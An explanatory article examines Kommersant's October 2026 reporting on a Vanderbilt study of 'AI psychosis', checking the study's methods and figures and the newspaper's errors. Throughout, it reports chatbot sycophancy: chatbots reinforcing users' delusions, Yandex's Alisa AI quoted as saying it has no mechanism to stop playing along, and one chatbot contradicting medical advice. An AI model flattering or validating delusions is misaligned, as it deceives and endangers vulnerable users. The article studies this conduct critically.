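# Kommersant's October 2026 report on AI psychosis and what Yandex's Alisa AI said about itself

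## What did Kommersant publish on 12 October 2026?

On 12 October 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant published three pieces about AI psychosis, an informal name for psychosis that begins or gets worse while a person is using a chatbot. The pieces were prompted by a study from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* by Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), which had appeared in the journal JAMA Psychiatry five days earlier. The main article, *Бот простит* (2026), added a comment from a Russian psychiatrist and a statement from Alisa AI (Alice AI in English), the chatbot assistant of the Russian technology company Yandex. Kommersant wrote that Alisa AI had "admitted" to the newspaper that it has no mechanism to stop it playing along with a user who holds delusional beliefs.

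Kommersant (Коммерсантъ) is a national daily that mostly covers politics and business, and one of Russia's three main business papers, alongside Vedomosti and RBK. Vladimir Yakovlev founded it in 1989, reviving a title that the Bolsheviks had shut down, and the businessman Alisher Usmanov has owned it since 2006. Its emblem is the hard sign at the end of its name, a silent letter that modern Russian spelling would leave out, and its journalists write "Ъ" to refer to the paper. Kommersant is also known for irony and wordplay.

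### The medical and technical terms

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses contact with reality, typically with delusions or hallucinations. A delusion is a false belief that persists despite clear evidence against it, such as a conviction that the secret services are sending the person messages through the television.

A first psychotic episode is the first time a person has psychotic symptoms. Researchers who work from medical files can't observe that moment, so Bergson and colleagues counted an episode as the first if the treatment team noted the patient's involvement with AI during their first psychiatric presentation for psychotic symptoms. A patient may have had symptoms for a while before seeing a psychiatrist.

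A large language model is a program that produces text after training on large amounts of it. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a 2026 review, names ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek among the chatbots that run on such models, and reports that ChatGPT alone was receiving 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. Kommersant mostly uses the everyday Russian word нейросеть, "neural network", for the same thing.

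Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It comes up in nearly every discussion of AI psychosis, because agreement is exactly what a person with a delusion seldom gets from other people. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, proposed that it works together with a chatbot's "hallucinations", with the user's own vulnerabilities and with the way the user engages with the chatbot. They called this mechanism provisional. (The word "hallucination" has two meanings in this literature. In a patient it means perceiving something that isn't there, and in a chatbot it means producing false information.)

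### Where the term "AI psychosis" comes from

People with psychosis have worked the technology of their day into their delusions for more than a century. After the internet spread, according to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, psychiatrists met patients who believed that websites, satellites or messaging apps were manipulating them. Unlike these technologies, a chatbot holds fluent conversations that adapt to the individual user.

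In 2023, before the phenomenon had its present name, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in a Schizophrenia Bulletin editorial that conversations with generative AI could worsen delusions in people already prone to psychosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, attributes his concern to how realistic the exchange seems and to the complexity of the technology, which users may understand so little that it leaves room for paranoia. After a run of reported cases, Dolan (2025) wrote in *ChatGPT psychosis?* that the hypothesis looked "uncomfortably prescient". Østergaard called for systematic research, and Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* described a growing number of anecdotes and a lack of evidence.

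The term "AI psychosis" spread through the press and social media in mid-2025. That August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) carried a Washington Post report in which mental health experts described it as an informal label that had caught on online, as "doomscrolling" had. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association said in the report that the phenomenon was too new for anyone to understand well and that the evidence was mostly anecdotal.

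Psychiatrists then adopted the label, with reservations. The Vanderbilt team cites Hudon and Stip's 2025 paper, *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, for the term. Hudon and Stip used it only as a descriptive label and said they did not intend to introduce a new syndrome. Some psychiatrists have objected to the word "psychosis" altogether, because the reported cases mostly involve delusions and seldom the hallucinations or disordered thinking that psychosis can also include.

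Another complaint is that the label lumps different things together. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous separated them by the chatbot's role, using a scheme he had developed with Matthew Flathers and Spencer Roux. The chatbot is a catalyst when it starts symptoms, an amplifier when it worsens existing ones, a co-author when it builds up a harmful story with the user over many exchanges, and an object when the delusion is about the chatbot itself. The Vanderbilt researchers sorted their cases by these four roles, and all three of Kommersant's pieces use the Russian names for them.

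AI psychosis is not in the International Classification of Diseases or any other official classification of diseases. Two months before Kommersant's article, the psychologist Rodion Chepalov explained that nobody can therefore get sick leave or a hospital bed for it, and that a doctor would have to diagnose some other condition if there were grounds for one (Life.ru, *Россиянам раскрыли, как распознать у себя «ИИ-психоз»*, 2026). In the Vanderbilt records, the patients whom Bergson and colleagues placed in their AI psychosis group had other diagnoses, such as schizophrenia, bipolar disorder with psychotic features and, most often, unspecified psychosis.

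Kommersant defined AI psychosis as a condition in which communication with a chatbot can provoke or intensify mental disorders that distort the perception of reality. This is broader than the definitions in the research. *The Parallel Consultation* limits the term to reports in which psychotic symptoms appeared or worsened at around the time of continuing chatbot use, and adds that such evidence cannot establish that the chatbot was the cause. Bergson and colleagues defined their category as "psychosis-worsening chatbot use", based on clinicians' notes. Kommersant also said that the term is already in use in the scientific literature, together with variants such as "AI-induced psychosis". That is correct, but Hudon and Stip use the term while denying that it names a diagnosis.

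### The explainer, the main article and the news item

All three pieces went online within fourteen minutes, going by the Moscow times printed on them.

Kommersant published the explainer first, at 16:46. *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026), roughly "How the study of AI's influence on the psyche was done", briefly describes how the researchers picked out 187 episodes from the medical histories of 73 people whose records mentioned AI, and how they divided these people into three groups. In the AI psychosis group, interaction with a chatbot had made the patient's condition worse. The neutral group had used chatbots harmlessly, for instance to look up recipes. Patients in the third group, "AI-related psychotic content", spoke of AI in their delusions, but their records contained no confirmed chatbot use. The explainer also gives the patients' ages, the share of cases involving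 ChatGPT and a percentage for each of the four roles. It includes no outside comment and does not mention Alisa AI.

The main article followed at 16:58, in the medicine section, under the headline "Бот простит" ("The bot will forgive"). The headline is a pun, one letter away from "Бог простит" ("God will forgive"), a stock Russian reply to someone asking for forgiveness. A news item published two minutes later ends with a link to the main article under the title "Бог простит", apparently a mistake by Kommersant's staff. The pun suits the subject because sycophantic chatbots are criticised for letting everything pass. A blunter line below the headline translates as "Communication with a neural network can cause AI psychosis".

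At 17:00 Kommersant published *Исследователи в США описали влияние чат-ботов на развитие ИИ-психоза* (2026) ("Researchers in the US described the influence of chatbots on the development of AI psychosis"), a brief item for the news feed. Almost all of its sentences come from the main article's introductory summary, findings about the AI psychosis group and paragraph on the four roles. The item omits Vanderbilt's name, so when it gives a percentage of those treated "in the centre", readers can't tell which centre this is. It also leaves out JAMA Psychiatry and identifies the Russian psychiatrist only as "a Russian expert".

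The news item also omits that the researchers sorted 73 patients into three groups. The main article gives the figure of 73 and mentions "other groups", but only the explainer defines them.

### What the main article contains

The article opens with a four-sentence summary. According to the summary, the American study is the first detailed description of such cases, and more than half the patients in the sample had experienced delusions or hallucinations for the first time after talking to a neural network. The Russian expert's reassurance comes next, followed by Alisa AI's statement.

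The body of the article begins with the study. Kommersant reports that the Vanderbilt researchers reviewed the electronic health records of 216,000 people who had sought psychiatric help between December 2022 and April 2026, and that 28 of them ended up in the AI psychosis group. The article then briefly describes these patients' histories and the chatbots' roles.

The 28 patients are 0.013% of everyone who received psychiatric care at the centre. Kommersant compares this figure with an estimate by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that about 0.01% of users' messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. The newspaper does not mention that the comparison is the researchers' own. Bergson and colleagues write in their discussion that their estimate "converges with" OpenAI's evidence, although theirs is a share of patients and OpenAI's is a share of messages.

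At this point Kommersant linked to its own earlier article, "Как чат-боты доводят пользователей до психбольницы, тюрьмы и могилы" ("How chatbots drive users to the psychiatric hospital, prison and the grave"). In that headline, Kommersant puts much more blame on chatbots than Bergson and colleagues do in the Vanderbilt study, since they state that their design cannot establish causation.

Kommersant next quoted Roman Suleymanov, an associate professor of psychiatry at RUDN University, the Peoples' Friendship University of Russia in Moscow, who was much calmer at first. The newspaper wrote that he "hastened to reassure the technophobes" that a neural network cannot turn a healthy person into a paranoiac from scratch. A few paragraphs earlier, it had reported three cases in which a chatbot set off symptoms in someone previously healthy, but it did not comment on the difference.

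Suleymanov also said that current language models, especially the free versions, have colossal clinical defects. According to him, the sense of a living presence, the humanlike voice and the instant replies act on patients' cognitive weak points. The models also sometimes produce convincing invented facts, which he called AI confabulations, and vulnerable people build these straight into their delusions. He said chatbots also violate therapeutic neutrality by being sycophantic. This basic principle of psychiatric work with delusions requires the clinician to keep a distance, neither trying to talk the patient out of the belief nor playing along with it.

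The same Russian verb, подыгрывать ("play along"), appears in both the psychiatrist Suleymanov's account of good practice and Kommersant's paraphrase of Alisa AI, so the chatbot seems to admit to the fault he describes.

### Who answered Kommersant's questions

Kommersant reports that it asked for data from Yandex, which makes Alisa AI, and from the makers of GigaChat, the chatbot of the Russian bank Sberbank, but received no replies. The newspaper does not specify what data it wanted. Since the sentence comes directly after OpenAI's estimate, Kommersant probably wanted comparable figures that only the companies could supply, such as how many of Russian users' conversations show signs of psychosis.

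Kommersant did get output from Alisa AI itself. A chatbot answers a journalist as it would any other user, without a press office reviewing the reply. A Yandex spokesperson could have consulted the engineers, looked at test results and committed the company to an answer. Nothing in Kommersant's wording indicates that anybody at Yandex wrote, checked or approved the sentence about playing along with delusions.

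Alisa can say things that no company would want to announce. The assistant is also built into Max, a messenger backed by the Russian state. Meduza's *Even the AI assistant inside Russia’s state-backed Max messenger* (2026) reports that in August 2026, journalists at the Russian outlet Verstka noticed Alisa telling Max users to install Telegram, Signal or WhatsApp instead. Its stated reasons included Max's lack of end-to-end encryption, which keeps a message unreadable to everyone except the sender and recipient. It would be strange to report this as Yandex's official advice on messengers.

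Kommersant did not attribute the statement about delusions to Yandex, but its wording makes that mistake easy. It used the verb призналась ("confessed"), which Russian uses for a person who admits something, in the feminine form because Alisa is a woman's name. Kommersant reported in its main article that Yandex had not replied, but its news item repeats the confession and omits the unanswered requests.

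## What did the Vanderbilt study do and find?

The study behind Kommersant's three pieces is a review of medical records. Clinicians at Vanderbilt had been seeing more patients with delusions about AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), and they reviewed the hospital's records to learn how common such cases were and who was at risk. Until then, most of the evidence came from case reports, opinion pieces and simulated conversations, though PsyPost reports that Danish researchers had already searched clinical notes from the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services.

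Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt found 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. Seventeen were in their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than among the other patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. This is the study's main finding, and its reliability depends on how the researchers identified the 28 patients.

### How the researchers chose the patients

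Bergson and colleagues extracted progress notes, the entries clinicians write about their contacts with a patient, from the reporting database of Epic, Vanderbilt's electronic health record software. The notes ran from 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's release, to 15 April 2026. The researchers started with 578,058 records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care, and searched for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "AI".

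They then kept only patients with a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder on file. The study would therefore exclude someone who became depressed while using a chatbot but had no psychotic symptoms, or someone in the early stages of psychosis whom no doctor had yet diagnosed. Two members of the team, Zachary Bergson and Sarah Vassall, read the notes and removed accidental matches. This left 187 encounters with 73 patients, 48 men and 25 women aged 17 to 81, with a median age of 32.

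Bergson and Vassall sorted the 73 patients into the groups that Kommersant's explainer described: AI psychosis (28), neutral use (17) and AI-related psychotic content (28). They included the last group to capture the range of ways AI appears in psychosis. A man who believes that an AI controls his thoughts may be in this group by mistake if he used a chatbot and nobody recorded it.

The two raters agreed 86.1% of the time, and a third researcher, Julia Sheffield, settled the disagreements. Some agreement is expected by chance, since two people sorting at random into groups of these sizes would agree about 35% of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for this, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it is roughly 0.79, which is good.

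Bergson and another colleague, Margaret Achee, next assigned each of the 28 AI psychosis cases to one of four chatbot roles, which the team had adopted before looking at the cases. Agreement was 83.3%, with a kappa of about 0.68 by the same method, and Sheffield again settled the disagreements. Finally, Bergson, Sheffield and Achee checked the records of all 73 patients to see whether the interaction with AI was part of a first psychotic episode.

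### How the groups compared

The P-value in the last column is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the groups did not really differ. Bergson and colleagues treated anything below .05 as significant.

| | AI psychosis (28) | Neutral use (17) | AI-related psychotic content (28) | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First psychotic episode | 17 (60.7%) | 3 (17.6%) | 8 (28.5%) | .006 |
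| Median age | 27.5 | 29 | 36.5 | .009 |
| Female | 9 (32.1%) | 2 (11.8%) | 14 (50.0%) | .03 |
| Unspecified psychosis | 8 (28.6%) | 0 | 14 (50.0%) | .001 (all diagnoses together) |
| Schizophrenia | 7 (25.0%) | 8 (47.1%) | 5 (17.9%) | as above |
| Earlier psychiatric hospitalisation | 16 (57.1%) | 14 (82.4%) | 22 (78.6%) | .12 |
| History of psychiatric medication | 25 (89.3%) | 16 (94.1%) | 24 (85.7%) | .68 |
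| History of outpatient treatment | 24 (85.7%) | 16 (94.1%) | 22 (78.6%) | .36 |
| History of suicide attempts | 5 (17.9%) | 7 (41.2%) | 9 (32.1%) | .22 |

First episodes were significantly more common in the AI psychosis group than in the neutral group (P = .006) and in the group with AI-related psychotic content (P = .03). The 60.7% is the share of AI psychosis patients who were in a first episode, so it doesn't show a first-episode patient's risk of AI psychosis. Calculating that risk would also require the number of first-episode patients Vanderbilt treated over the period, which the article doesn't give.

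The groups are so small that reclassifying one patient could change a result. If the reviewers had judged 16 of the 28 patients to be in a first episode instead of 17, the P-value for the comparison with AI-related psychotic content would have been about .06, above the researchers' threshold. The published P-values also match those from Fisher's exact test on the raw counts, with no correction for multiple comparisons. The difference from the neutral group is more robust and would remain significant after such a correction.

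Patients with AI psychosis were younger than those with AI-related psychotic content (P = .02). They were also more likely than the neutral group to have a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis (P = .03, corrected for multiple comparisons). Psychiatrists often use this label early on, before they can tell which disorder a patient has, so the diagnosis fits the high number of first episodes. But it can't only be a sign of early illness, because half of the patients with AI-related psychotic content also had it, and most of them were not in a first episode.

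Bergson and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups in clinical history (hospitalisation, medication, outpatient treatment and suicide attempts). But about 57% of the 28 patients in the AI psychosis group had been in a psychiatric hospital before, against 82% of the 17 in the neutral group, and a test with so few patients can easily miss a real difference of that size.

The same figures show that many of the first-episode patients had received psychiatric care before, as a first psychotic episode can come after years of depression or anxiety. Of the 28 patients, 17 were in a first episode and 16 had an earlier psychiatric hospitalisation, so at least five of the first-episode patients had been hospitalised before. By the same arithmetic, at least 13 of the 17 had a history of outpatient treatment and at least 14 had a history of psychiatric medication, although some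 of this treatment may have begun during the episode.

### Do clinicians question first-episode patients more fully?

The researchers could count only what clinicians had written down, and most clinicians had no routine for asking about chatbots. Thomas Pollak, a psychiatrist at King's College London, told TIME that clinicians should ask patients with a history of psychosis about their AI use to help prevent relapses. Such conversations are still rare, however, and some in the field dismiss AI psychosis as scaremongering. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, which sets out what to ask, appeared after the study period. *The Parallel Consultation* points out that patients may also tell a doctor that they use a chatbot but not what they discuss with it.

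Clinicians probably ask first-episode patients more questions than other patients. They look for whatever might have triggered the psychosis, such as drugs, a physical illness, lost sleep or a recent shock, and usually speak to the family as well. A relapse in long-standing schizophrenia often has a familiar explanation, such as the patient stopping medication. If clinicians therefore find out about chatbot use more often in first-episode patients, the 60.7% is too high.

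However, questioning first-episode patients more fully should also reveal more harmless chatbot use, such as asking for recipes, and those patients would go into the neutral group. Only 17.6% of the neutral group were in a first episode, so fuller questioning can't by itself explain the gap.

The gap could still be partly artificial for two reasons. First, long-term patients have more appointments and so more chances to mention a chatbot in passing. This would fill the neutral group with people whose first episode was long ago, and 16 of its 17 members did have a history of outpatient treatment. Second, clinicians trying to explain a new psychosis have more reason to write that the chatbot made things worse, so they might record the same ChatGPT use as a cause of deterioration in a new patient but as a hobby in a long-term one.

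Bergson and colleagues list this kind of problem, called ascertainment bias, among their limitations, but they don't estimate its size or direction. Another weakness is that Bergson took part in all the ratings, so at least one of the people deciding whether an episode was the first had also judged whether the chatbot had made the patient worse.

Age is another possible explanation. Schizophrenia and related disorders tend to emerge in adolescence and early adulthood, which is also when people use generative AI the most, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*. Young people would then be over-represented among both heavy chatbot users and patients having a first episode, even if the two were unrelated. Age may explain some of the difference from the patients with AI-related psychotic content, whose median age was nine years higher. It doesn't explain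 the difference from the neutral group, which had far fewer first episodes but almost the same median age as the AI psychosis group.

First-episode patients are probably over-represented in the AI psychosis group, but the size of the difference is uncertain. All the patients came from a single academic medical centre in Tennessee, and the study doesn't include people who never sought psychiatric help. A hospital could settle much of this by asking every patient with psychosis the same questions about AI, and Bergson and colleagues recommend routine assessment of that kind.

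### Why early psychosis might be a vulnerable time

The researchers think people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be particularly vulnerable to interactions with AI that worsen their symptoms. Sheffield, a psychologist and associate professor at Vanderbilt, told Psychiatric News that this might be because psychosis is confusing and odd when it begins, and people need to make sense of it. They turn to generative AI because they are "hungry for answers".

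This is plausible. Someone who has had schizophrenia for ten years has usually heard a doctor explain the voices or suspicions, whether or not they accept the explanation, but someone in the first weeks of illness has no such explanation and can discuss the symptoms with a chatbot at any hour. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, lists the reinforcement and validation of delusional beliefs among the proposed links between chatbots and harm. Taylor, the psychiatry chair at the University of Michigan, is especially worried about people whose age, mental health or social situation already makes them prone to psychosis, according to the university's *AI and psychosis*.

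The Vanderbilt study did not test Sheffield's explanation, because the researchers did not interview the patients or read their conversations. Sheffield also spoke of evidence that AI could worsen psychosis in people at clinical high risk, who have warning signs but no psychotic disorder yet. Such evidence would have to come from elsewhere, because the Vanderbilt study included only patients who already had a diagnosis.

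If Sheffield is right, the illness comes first and drives the person to the chatbot, whose answers then make the illness worse. But the notes would look much the same if the answers had no effect and the psychosis were getting worse on its own, as early psychosis often does without treatment.

She advised clinicians to take the patient's experience seriously, because if patients go to a chatbot for help understanding what is happening, a clinician who does so may be able to draw them back towards doctors and family. She also suggested regularly asking patients how much they use AI, in case it is causing them to isolate themselves.

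### What role did the chatbots play?

Bergson and Achee classified the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 of the 28 cases (64.3%), as the object of the delusion in six (21.4%) and as a catalyst in three (10.7%). They did not classify it as a co-author in any case, and one case fitted none of the four roles.

John Torous, who helped devise the roles, gave Harvard Gazette an example of an amplifier. A patient has a mental illness under control, then starts a fake romance with a chatbot that keeps them up all night, and begins to withdraw from other people. As an example of an object, he described someone who is developing schizophrenia and comes to believe that the chatbot has supernatural powers. Torous said that this person would probably go on to develop schizophrenia even without the chatbot.

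His second example raises a problem with the Vanderbilt categories. The researchers defined AI psychosis as chatbot use that worsens psychosis, but in six of the 28 patients they included, the chatbot was the object of the delusion. A patient can have a delusion about a chatbot without the chatbot making it worse, just as other patients have had delusions about radio and television. The notes on these six patients may have contained other signs of harm, but the published article doesn't describe their cases individually.

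Torous and the Vanderbilt team also define amplifiers differently. In the interview, Torous used the word for patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions. Bergson and colleagues require only that the symptoms existed before the chatbot made them worse, and they write of "emerging or pre-existing" symptoms. Only 11 of the 28 patients were not in a first episode, so at least seven of the 18 amplifier cases must have been first episodes. In those cases, somebody had to judge from the notes whether the first symptoms appeared before or after the chatbot became involved. If they appeared after, the chatbot would be a catalyst, the role that bears on whether a chatbot can make a healthy person psychotic.

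The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the four roles as a way of rating patients. Two raters who agree that a note describes an amplifier can still both be wrong about what happened. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms, lists the original proposal as a viewpoint article, so the roles began as a way to organise the discussion.

The absence of co-authors may reflect what clinicians wrote down more than what patients experienced. Recognising a co-author requires seeing how a story grew over many exchanges, and a clinician with limited time is unlikely to record that. Torous's example was a British teenager who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the queen. What the chatbot had told him came out through court records.

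Conversation logs can contain information that the notes lack. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) includes excerpts from a chatbot's conversations with a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. The chatbot had appeared to support his delusions and had contradicted medical advice. He was diagnosed with a drug-induced manic episode, so even with the logs it is hard to say how ill he would have been without the chatbot. López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, describes other psychiatrists' hopes for such logs, and Bergson and colleagues call for studies that follow patients over time and include their chat logs.

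### Did GPT-4o's sycophancy play a part?

Bergson and colleagues report that 24 of the 28 cases (85.7%) date from after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. They write that the high number coincides with documented sycophancy in that model, but that their study design cannot establish causation.

The study covers 40.5 months, about 23 of them (57%) after the release of GPT-4o. If cases had occurred at a steady rate, about 16 of the 28 would have fallen after the release, roughly eight fewer than actually did. The rate rose from about one case every four months before the release to about one a month after it, an increase of roughly four and a half times. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about once in a thousand times.

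The number of cases rose, but so did the number of people using chatbots. ChatGPT passed 100 million users within two months of its launch and had 700 million weekly users by 2025. That growth could explain the whole increase in cases, even if each conversation was no more dangerous than before. Clinicians were also becoming more alert to the problem. By late 2025, a Vanderbilt psychiatrist who had read about AI psychosis or seen a colleague's patient was more likely to ask about chatbots and note the answer than one working in early 2023.

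It is also unclear how many of the patients used GPT-4o. ChatGPT was documented in 15 of the 28 cases, but the article doesn't say which model those patients used. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, about eight months before the study ended. May 2024 may also be the wrong starting point, because the OpenAI statement that the researchers cite on GPT-4o's sycophancy is from 29 April 2025, when the company withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering.

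The timing therefore adds very little to the case against GPT-4o. The 24 cases are roughly what one would expect whether or not its sycophancy had harmed people. It would be more useful to know the monthly number of cases relative to the number of patients who used chatbots, and which model each patient used. A fall in that rate after August 2025 would be some evidence against the model. For now, the better evidence on GPT-4o comes from simulated conversations, in which researchers can give the same delusional messages to different models.

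### What changed between the preprint and the published paper

The team had released an earlier version in June 2026 as a preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*. Its abstract has the same 73 patients, three groups and main percentages. The search period ended on 1 April 2026 in the preprint and on 15 April in the journal, so the extra two weeks added no patients.

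The preprint's abstract describes ChatGPT as the "matching keyword" for 53.6% of the AI psychosis patients, while the journal version describes it as the documented AI product in those cases. The preprint's wording makes it clearer that the figure depends on the word a clinician used. A doctor who wrote only "AI" or "chatbot" may well have meant ChatGPT, so its real share could be higher.

The researchers' conclusions were more cautious in the journal version than in the preprint. The preprint's subtitle included the phrase "evidence of the new clinical phenomenon", and in the abstract they described AI psychosis as an "infrequent but real phenomenon". Neither phrase is in the journal version, which has a plainer title. They also wrote in the preprint that most patients had presented after the release of GPT-4o, which they described as "more sycophantic", though they did not mention causation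 in the abstract. They stated as a finding that AI had most often exacerbated an existing condition by reinforcing distorted ideas. In JAMA Psychiatry, they describe their analysis of the chatbots' roles as exploratory and write that conversational AI "may amplify" symptoms.

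## How accurately did Kommersant report the study, and how did other outlets frame it?

Kommersant reported most of the study's numbers correctly, and its explainer is a decent short summary. But it got the most important sentence in the main article wrong, writing that 73 people had ended up in hospital after talking to AI. The researchers found 28 patients whose psychosis worsened with chatbot use, and didn't report how many of them were in hospital at the time.

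Kommersant also printed two wrong percentages and a case that isn't in the study. All three errors had appeared five days earlier on N+1, a Russian popular science site. American and Chinese outlets avoided these mistakes, though some were careless about cause and effect.

### What Kommersant got right

Kommersant's main article correctly gave the hospital, the journal and the study period, and rounded 215,712 patients to 216,000. Its figures for patients with AI psychosis (28, or 0.013% of everyone receiving psychiatric care), first episodes (17) and catalyst cases (three) match the paper. It also correctly reported that the chatbot usually amplified ideas that were already distorted.

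The explainer has more figures, and nearly all of them are right. Eight of the 28 patients with AI-related psychotic content were in a first episode, which is 28.6%, but Kommersant repeated the incorrect 28.5% that Bergson and colleagues printed.

Some of the explainer's mistakes are minor. Kommersant gave the patients' average age as 32, using a phrase (средний возраст) that normally refers to the mean. The researchers reported a median of 32 and no mean. Because the ages ranged from 17 to 81, the mean was probably a few years higher.

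Kommersant also called the patients "participants in the study", which might make readers think they took part in an experiment. The researchers only read existing records, and Vanderbilt's ethics board let them do so without asking for the patients' consent.

### Did 73 people end up in hospital after talking to AI?

According to Kommersant's main article, the researchers singled out 73 people "who ended up in hospital after a conversation with artificial intelligence". These were the patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI. For 28 of them, the notes contained no evidence that they had used a chatbot. Another 17 had used one harmlessly, for example to ask ChatGPT for a recipe. Kommersant's description therefore included 45 patients (62%) whose notes showed either no chatbot use or only harmless use.

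Kommersant had the information to avoid this, since it had already described all three groups correctly in the explainer.

The word "hospital" is a separate problem. Bergson and colleagues counted 187 "encounters", the usual term in American medical records for any contact between a patient and a clinician, including outpatient appointments as well as hospital stays. Some of the 73 patients were probably in hospital, since psychosis often leads to admission, but the paper doesn't give a number. It has hospital figures only for earlier stays, and 52 of the 73 patients had been in hospital before.

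The mistake may have come from a translation. Oleg Lishchuk (2026) reported the study for N+1 on 7 October, the day it appeared, in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* ("Patients with AI psychosis were most often experiencing psychosis for the first time"). He translated "encounters" as поступления, which in a medical context means hospital admissions, and used the same word for the 578,058 records the researchers started with. If these had all been admissions, the average person who received any mental health care at Vanderbilt would have been admitted 2.7 times in less than three and a half years, which is hardly believable.

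The Russian word обращения, used for people seeking medical help in any setting, would have been closer. Kommersant used the related verb when it correctly described the 216,000 patients as people who had sought psychiatric help. In the explainer it called the 187 encounters "episodes", which is vague but doesn't imply a hospital stay. It then used "episodes" for patients as well, writing that the chatbot was an amplifier in 18 episodes, which readers could easily take to mean 18 of the 187 encounters.

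Kommersant made another mistake in the main article's page description, a short text that search engines can display under a link. It wrote that the American study had identified 73 patients with AI psychosis, but the correct number is 28. The page title of Kommersant's explainer has the correct figure, so a search could show two Kommersant links about the same study with different numbers of patients.

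According to the description, "experts" also note that chatbots can amplify delusions because they have no mechanism for refusing to play along. In the article itself, the claim about the missing mechanism comes from Alisa AI, which was describing only itself. Anyone who read only the search result would think experts had established this about chatbots in general.

In the description of the news item, Kommersant made a different error, writing that the study had found a link between talking to chatbots and mental disorders. To find such a link, the researchers would have had to compare people who use chatbots with people who don't, but they compared three groups of patients who all already had a psychotic disorder.

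### More than half of which patients?

Kommersant wrote in its summary that more than half the sample first had delusions or hallucinations after talking to a neural network. This claim is based on the 17 first episodes among the 28 patients with AI psychosis.

The next paragraph, however, mentions only one sample, the 73 people who supposedly ended up in hospital. More than half of 73 would be at least 37 people, but 28 patients (38%) across all three groups were actually having a first episode, and eight of those 28 had no documented chatbot use.

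The word "after" is a bigger problem because it suggests that the conversations came before the psychosis. The researchers' definition of a first episode doesn't establish that order.

The researchers' own ratings contradict Kommersant's order of events for some of the 17 patients. At least seven were amplifier cases, in which the symptoms came first, and the raters found only three catalyst cases. Kommersant could have correctly written that 17 of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode when clinicians noted their chatbot use.

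The explainer is more accurate on this point too. There, Kommersant wrote that psychotic symptoms had appeared for the first time in 60.7% of the AI psychosis group and did not use the word "after".

Below the main article's headline, Kommersant went further, saying that communication with a neural network "can cause" AI psychosis. This is partly excusable, because the researchers use causal verbs such as "worsens" and "precipitates" in their definitions. Their warning that the study cannot establish causation is easy to miss, because it comes only near the end, in the second half of a sentence about GPT-4o.

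Kommersant used the first half of that sentence but left out the warning. Its explainer gave the share of cases after the release of GPT-4o and added in brackets that the model is known for tending to agree with the user. Readers will naturally conclude that the agreeable model was responsible for the cases, a conclusion the researchers said they could not draw.

### Who were the patients compared with?

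The main article and the news item contain two misleading statements about how the AI psychosis patients differed from others. The main problem is that Kommersant didn't explain who the others were.

First, Kommersant wrote that these patients did not differ "from the rest" on the classic risk factors, such as hospitalisations, psychiatric medication and suicide attempts. The previous sentence gave their share of everyone who received psychiatric care at the centre, so "the rest" appears to mean the other 216,000 people. A reader would conclude that someone with AI psychosis has the same psychiatric history as an average patient. But the researchers compared the 28 patients only with the 45 in the two other groups, all of whom also had a psychotic disorder.

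Kommersant wrote that people with AI psychosis were younger than patients in the other groups and more often had a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis. In the study, they were significantly younger than the group with AI-related psychotic content but about the same age as the neutral group.

Kommersant's statement about the diagnosis is less accurate. Nobody in the neutral group had unspecified psychosis, but half of the patients with AI-related psychotic content did. Altogether, 14 of the 45 patients in these two comparison groups (31.1%) had the diagnosis, compared with 28.6% of the AI psychosis group. Patients with AI psychosis therefore received it slightly less often, the opposite of what Kommersant reported.

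Lishchuk reported the same two results on N+1, writing that the patients were younger and more often had the diagnosis. He gave the P-values but didn't name the comparison group, which left the statement about age incomplete. Kommersant wrote that the comparison was with "other groups", which made the statement incorrect.

### Where do 63.4% and 4.6% come from?

Kommersant's explainer gives these figures for the chatbots' roles:

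| Role | Patients, according to Kommersant | Percentage printed | Patients in the paper | Correct percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | 18 | 63.4% | 18 | 64.3% |
| Object | 6 | 21.4% | 6 | 21.4% |
| Catalyst | 3 | 10.7% | 3 | 10.7% |
| Co-author | 1 | 4.6% | 0 | 0% |
| None of the four | not mentioned | not mentioned | 1 | 3.6% |

Eighteen out of 28 is 64.3%, and one out of 28 is 3.6%. The figure of 63.4% looks like 64.3% with two digits swapped, and 4.6% differs from 3.6% in its first digit.

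These one-percentage-point differences don't change anything about the study, but the co-author case is more serious. Kommersant reported it in all three pieces, although Bergson and colleagues found no such patient. It is perhaps the most disturbing of the four roles, and Kommersant's readers would believe it had happened to someone in the study.

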